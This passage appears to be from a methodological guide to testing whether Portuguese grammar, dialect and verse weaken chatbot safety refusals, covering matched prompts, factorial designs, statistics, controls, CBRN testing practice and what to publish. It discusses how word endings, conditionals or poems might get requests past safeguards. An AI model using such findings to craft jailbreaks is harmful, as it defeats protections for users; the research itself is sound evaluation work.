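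None of the three projects used prompts that people wrote from scratch in Portuguese. Two began with English requests and the third with synthetic statements. In other languages, tests with local material have found problems that translated tests missed. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian, has seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism and misinterpretation of the national philosophy, Pancasila. A Portuguese equivalent might cover fraud involving Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, or false information about Brazil's electronic voting machines.

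The lack of informal Portuguese in safety tests is a particular problem because results from other languages conflict, so developers cannot use them to predict how a chatbot will respond to a Brazilian teenager's slang. In the IndoSafety results that Mustafa and Wu summarise, models gave unsafe answers substantially more often to colloquial Indonesian than to formal Indonesian. In BanglaSafe, casual Bengali drew fewer unsafe answers than newspaper Bengali.

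A set with parallel prompts in Brazilian and European Portuguese would also help show whether safety failures come from inflection or from a shortage of training text, a question that applies to every language. The two varieties share most of their inflection, but there is far more Brazilian training text. Models often still use Brazilian forms even when the prompt asks for European Portuguese. In a test of this by Simplício and colleagues, where higher scores mean more European usage, Llama 3.1-8B scored 27.8 and AMALIA 95.9. If a model refused a request in Brazilian Portuguese but answered the same request in European Portuguese, a shortage of training text would be a more likely cause than the amount of inflection, although differences in pronouns and vocabulary could still contribute.

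## How to build a test in which linguistic features are variables

In Portuguese, an infinitive after *para* ("in order to") can take the ending *-mos* to agree with "we". The ending is usually optional if the main verb already shows that the subject is "we", so testers can add or drop it to change a request's inflection while keeping its meaning and almost everything else the same.

| | Without the ending | With the ending |
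|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for a harmful request | *De que precisamos para trocar a fechadura?* | *De que precisamos para trocarmos a fechadura?* |
| Harmless counterpart | *De que precisamos para trocar a lâmpada?* | *De que precisamos para trocarmos a lâmpada?* |

The top row means "What do we need to change the lock?" and the bottom row is the same question about a light bulb. If a model refused the harmful request less often when it contained *-mos*, neither the language nor the topic could explain the difference.

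### From a list of intents to judged answers

The tester starts by listing intents, which describe what the user wants to achieve without fixing the wording. Settling the list first prevents writers from picking requests that happen to suit one version. Some intents should be local, such as fraud involving Pix, because models may be unusually good at refusing requests from well-known English collections.

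Native speakers then write both versions of each request. Other speakers, who don't know the hypothesis, rate how natural, formal and threatening each version sounds. Some raters may find *trocarmos* a little heavy, and if they consistently rate it as more formal, the test has changed register as well as inflection. The ending should also go on a word that signals the harm. If only the verb's object signals it, breaking up the verb leaves that word intact.

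Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart with the same grammar. The writer can keep the verb and change its object, so that a request to kill a person becomes one to kill a process on a computer. Native speakers should check the harmful and harmless labels too, since reviewers in the study by Neuwinger and colleagues disputed many of the "harmless" labels.

The counterparts also help check comprehension. If a model gives sensible advice about the light bulb in both versions, it has handled the ending. It might still misunderstand the harmful word, so the tester asks about that word's meaning in a separate conversation.

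The model answers every prompt several times, with the same randomness settings that users get. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against reducing the randomness to get steadier scores. A model that answers a harmful request 40% of the time could appear to always refuse if the randomness were removed.

Several judges should score the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model judges score 141 answers to AILuminate prompts. Differences involving the judges accounted for about 73% of the uncertainty in the average safety score. Messing projected that three judges with three wordings of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times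 the cost.

Three judges can still make the same mistakes, so native speakers need to label a sample of the answers without knowing which version of the prompt produced them. Most answers will probably be safe, so a purely random sample would contain few unsafe ones. The tester should instead draw equal numbers from the answers the judges called safe and those they called unsafe, then weight the results to match the full set. The tester should report the judges' error rates separately for each version.

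The harmless counterparts and the count of off-target answers make the result much easier to interpret.

| What happens when the ending is added | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More harmful requests answered, harmless ones treated as before | The ending weakens the safeguard |
| Fewer refusals of both harmful and harmless requests | The model is more willing in general |
| More off-target answers to both | The model misunderstands the ending |

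### Sixty kinds of poem

A test of verse needs more variables. Suppose a tester wants to test five metres (the seven-syllable *redondilha maior* and four kinds of ten-syllable line), with and without rhyme, with and without line breaks, in the Portuguese of Brazil, Portugal and Angola. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 combinations, or cells. With 100 intents and ten answers to each prompt, each model must produce 60,000 answers. Including the harmless counterpart of each intent doubles that number.

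Writing the poems would probably be harder than collecting the answers. Line breaks affect only the layout, so each intent needs 30 different texts, and 100 intents need 3,000. Adding a counterpart for each text brings the total to 6,000. A poet who wrote ten texts a day would need 600 working days.

A fractional design tests only some of the cells, chosen so that the comparisons remain fair. The design in the table uses eight of the 16 cells formed by two metres, two national varieties, and the presence or absence of rhyme and of line breaks.

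| Cell | Metre | Rhyme | Line breaks | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 syllables | No | No | Brazil |
| 2 | 7 syllables | No | Yes | Portugal |
| 3 | 7 syllables | Yes | No | Portugal |
| 4 | 7 syllables | Yes | Yes | Brazil |
| 5 | 10 syllables | No | No | Portugal |
| 6 | 10 syllables | No | Yes | Brazil |
| 7 | 10 syllables | Yes | No | Brazil |
| 8 | 10 syllables | Yes | Yes | Portugal |

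Four cells have rhyme and four don't. Each group contains two cells of each metre, two of each layout and two of each variety, so comparing the groups gives the average effect of rhyme without mixing in the average effects of metre, layout or variety.

The smaller design makes it harder to study interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, ten-syllable lines might weaken refusals more in European Portuguese, whose speakers drop many unstressed vowels. To look for this, the tester would compare cells 1, 4, 5 and 8 with cells 2, 3, 6 and 7. But the same comparison tests whether rhyme works better with line breaks, which is also plausible because line breaks make rhymes easier to notice. The design can't separate the two interactions, a problem statisticians call confounding or aliasing.

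*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that such designs rely on the unwanted interactions being small. That assumption is risky for verse, so testing all 16 cells would be better here. The tester could add a fifth variable with two settings, such as register, and still use only 16 cells. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes a design of this kind, in which researchers trained small language models with 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five ingredients. Such a design separates all the individual effects and all the interactions between pairs of variables, provided that interactions among three or more are small.

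No such shortcut exists for the original 60 cells. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) describes balanced designs, in which every pair of settings must occur equally often. With five metres and three varieties, the number of cells must be a multiple of 15. It must also be a multiple of four because there are two yes-or-no variables, so the smallest balanced design has 60 cells.

A tester who needs all five metres can accept some imbalance and use a program such as SAS's OPTEX procedure to choose the most informative cells. Estimating the average, the individual effects and all the interactions between pairs takes 30 coefficients, so the subset must have at least 30 cells. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a test with an uneven subset of 167 configurations in which all 28 pairwise interactions could be estimated, though some much less precisely than others.

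| Design | Cells | Answers per model | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 60,000 | Nothing |
| Uneven subset | 30 or more | 30,000 or more | Interactions among three or more variables; equal precision |
| Two metres, two varieties | 16 | 16,000 | Three metres and one variety |
| Half of those 16 cells | 8 | 8,000 | Also the ability to separate pairwise interactions |

### Which coefficient would support the morphology hypothesis

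English infinitives have no equivalent of *-mos*, so comparing the two languages requires a feature that both have. The conditional is a good choice because it raised attack success in English and the two languages form it differently. English uses the separate word *would*, and Portuguese uses an ending, as in *trocaria* ("would change"). If the morphology hypothesis is right, the conditional should weaken refusals more in Portuguese than in English.

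A logistic model can test this prediction. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, then:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁F + β₂L + β₃(F × L) + u + v

F is 1 for a conditional and 0 for a command. L is 1 for Portuguese and 0 for English. The term u accounts for differences in how often intents draw harmful answers, whatever the wording, and v accounts for such differences between models. The left side is the logarithm of the odds; a probability of 10%, for example, has odds of 1 to 9.

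A positive β₁ would mean that conditionals are riskier than commands in English. A positive β₂ would mean that Portuguese commands are riskier than English ones. This general language effect could come from scarce safety training, a poor translation or a biased judge, as could the language term in the item-response model. β₃ is the coefficient that bears on morphology, because it measures how much more the conditional adds to risk in Portuguese than in English.

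| Invented rates of harmful answers | Command | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 10% |
| Portuguese, β₃ = 0 | 10% | 19% |
| Portuguese, β₃ = 0.6 | 10% | 30% |

In the middle row, the conditional adds nine percentage points in Portuguese and five in English, but it multiplies the odds by about 2.1 in both languages, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. A tester who looked only at percentage points might think these figures support the hypothesis. Testers should choose the scale before collecting data and report the percentages as well.

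Without the interaction term β₃, the test would be useless for this purpose, because the most important result about morphology would be counted as noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), for example, fits separate terms for language, prompt and provider but none for their interactions, and notes that any interactions therefore end up in the leftover variation.

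Even a clearly positive β₃ wouldn't prove that inflection causes the effect, because the training data may also contain fewer refusals of conditional requests in Portuguese. A larger study could replace L with two measurements for each language, one of inflection and one of training data, and test how each changes the effect of the conditional. It would need many languages and a term for the remaining differences between them.

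The terms u and v let the overall rate differ between intents and models, but the effect of the conditional may also differ between them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding terms for such differences where the data allow it. Without these terms, the analysis can make an effect found in a few models look more general than it is.

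Few studies test enough models to estimate v well. The same guide treats results from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Messing avoids the problem by treating models as a deliberate selection instead of a random sample. A tester with six models could do the same by estimating the effect separately for each and limiting the conclusion to those six.

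Testing many features also raises the risk of a false positive. If ten features have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main tests for this and labelled the rest exploratory. For a test of Portuguese, β₃ or the effect of *-mos* would belong among the main tests.

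### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference that the tester wants to detect. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of the requests in one version and 10% in the other. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For independent prompts with one answer each, Miller's formula becomes:

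n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 5% and 10%, the brackets contain 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the difference squared is 0.0025, so each condition needs about 430 prompts.

Using the same intents in both versions reduces the number of intents needed, because a request that draws a harmful answer in one version is more likely to draw one in the other. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, about 230 intents are enough. The 100 intents in the verse example would be too few to compare two cells. With the same correlation, the test could detect the difference this reliably only if the second rate reached about 13%. Comparing all the rhymed poems with all the unrhymed ones is more precise because it averages many poems for each intent, but it still covers only 100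 intents.

It might seem easier to write 43 prompts and collect ten answers to each, which also gives 430 answers. But a model that answers a request once is likely to answer it again, so the extra answers add less information than new prompts. *GYROval* gives a standard formula for the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and the 430 answers are equivalent to about 78 independent ones (430 ÷ 5.5). If the model always treats a prompt the same way, ρ is 1 and the 430 answers are equivalent to 43 independent ones.

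Repeating each prompt still helps when a model answers inconsistently. In an example by Miller where prompts vary widely in difficulty, collecting two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. Repetition can reduce the variance by at most two-thirds in this example, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts.

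Translations of a prompt aren't independent either. Miller's example is MGSM, which contains the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. For one model, treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the versions of each question gave 1.62.

Detecting an interaction takes far more data. A test would need about 1,040 independent prompts in each of the four cells to detect the β₃ of 0.6 in the invented example with the same reliability, though using the same intents throughout would probably reduce this number. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns more generally that if an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a follow-up with the same number of people in each group has only a 51% chance of detecting that a second factor eliminates the effect. A safety test that is just large enough to show that conditionals matter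 in Portuguese is therefore too small to show that they matter more in Portuguese than in English.

### Controls for rarity, data and register

Extra prompts make an estimate more precise but can't show what caused the difference. That depends on the controls.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verse works because its wording is unusual | Prose that is equally unusual | Verse still draws more harmful answers |
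| Inflected languages have less training data | Languages with similar data and different inflection | The more inflected languages are still less safe |
| The languages differ in script, culture or translation | Inflection varied within one language | The gap appears within that language |
| The inflected version sounds more formal | Formal wording without the extra ending | Only the ending changes the refusal rate |

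To match prose to a poem, the tester needs a measure of how unusual each text is. A separate language model can supply one by giving the probability of each token after the ones before it:

rarity = −(sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities) ÷ number of characters

The tester measures rarity per character rather than per token, so that a text doesn't seem ordinary just because the tokeniser cuts it into many predictable pieces. For each poem, a writer produces several prose versions with the same request, the same explicit words for the harm and about the same length. The tester keeps the version whose rarity is closest to the poem's. If the poems and the matched prose draw harmful answers equally often, unusual wording is enough to explain the effect of verse.

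Turkish and Vietnamese would make a useful pair for separating the effects of inflection from those of the amount of training data, though one pair couldn't settle the matter. Both use the Latin alphabet and have a fair amount of text on the web, but Turkish is agglutinative and Vietnamese words don't inflect. The amount of safety training also matters, and developers rarely disclose it by language. With an open model, the tester could control it by training the model further on the same number of matched refusals in each language, then testing it on new requests.

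Varying inflection within one language is the strongest of these controls. It can also help show whether tokenisation plays a part. If splitting words weakens refusals, the ending should have a larger effect on verbs whose *-mos* forms the tokeniser splits into more pieces. An equal effect on all verbs would suggest that something else about the ending matters, such as its formality. The tester would have to match the verbs for frequency, because common forms are more likely to stay whole.

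### High-risk domains

Some requests are too dangerous to handle like ordinary test items. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The brief gives recommendations for evaluations that involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

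The brief recommends measuring uplift in these domains, not only whether the model complies. Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what the user could get without it. Measuring it requires a baseline in the language of the test, such as what a person could find by searching the web in Portuguese. A fluent answer that repeats easily available facts may violate a policy but provide little uplift.

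The Forum also recommends that native speakers write the test items, and that the people who design and grade the tests combine fluency with expertise in the weapons or cyber domain. Testers should validate model judges separately in each language. They should also report results by language, dialect, type of harm and method of attack, and how much the raters disagreed, instead of one overall score. In support, the brief describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Model judges and human experts disagreed substantially in several languages, most in Japanese and Telugu.

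Another recommendation is to test the model separately from the finished product, which may include filters that screen prompts and answers. In a study of grammar, this would show whether an unusual verb form gets past the filter, the model or both.

Since nobody can test thousands of languages in full, the brief suggests three levels of coverage: full tests for priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource ones. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can choose any language.

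These recommendations mostly suit a controlled test, but requests written independently in each language can't be matched. Writers could partly solve this by creating the matched versions from a native Portuguese request. The brief also recommends testing combinations of language, culture and fluency, which helps find failures but makes their causes harder to separate. It includes no data on whether the practices it recommends find more failures, and it doesn't discuss grammar.

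A study of inflection has little reason to use CBRN requests, because less dangerous ones, such as requests about common scams, can show whether a word ending changes refusals. The study needs hundreds of prompts and many native speakers to write and check them, and according to the brief, translators, translation services and annotation platforms can all leak sensitive material.

### What to publish and what to withhold

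Publishing harmful prompts may help attackers, and developers may also train on them, which would make a good score much less meaningful. But if researchers withhold everything, others can't check the results, as with the handwritten poems that Bisconti and colleagues tested. The Forum's approach is to publish methods and overall results, keep sensitive items private, replace items regularly, and describe each test in a datasheet that covers its threat model, baseline and cultural assumptions.

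Researchers testing linguistic features can usually disclose more than that. They can publish the grammatical codes, the rules for scansion, the instructions to writers and judges, the statistical code, and the number of refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers in every cell, all without printing a harmful request.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the harmless counterparts. They would let outsiders check whether a line scans or an ending sounds natural, but each differs from a harmful prompt by only a word or two, so a reader could often reconstruct the original. This matters little for plain questions, because anyone could write them. If a poem reliably gets past safeguards, it would be safer to replace its counterpart with other harmless poems written under the same rules.

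To let outsiders check the private items, the tester can allow vetted researchers to inspect them or have an independent body run them. NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Before running the test, the tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody replaced the prompts after seeing the results.
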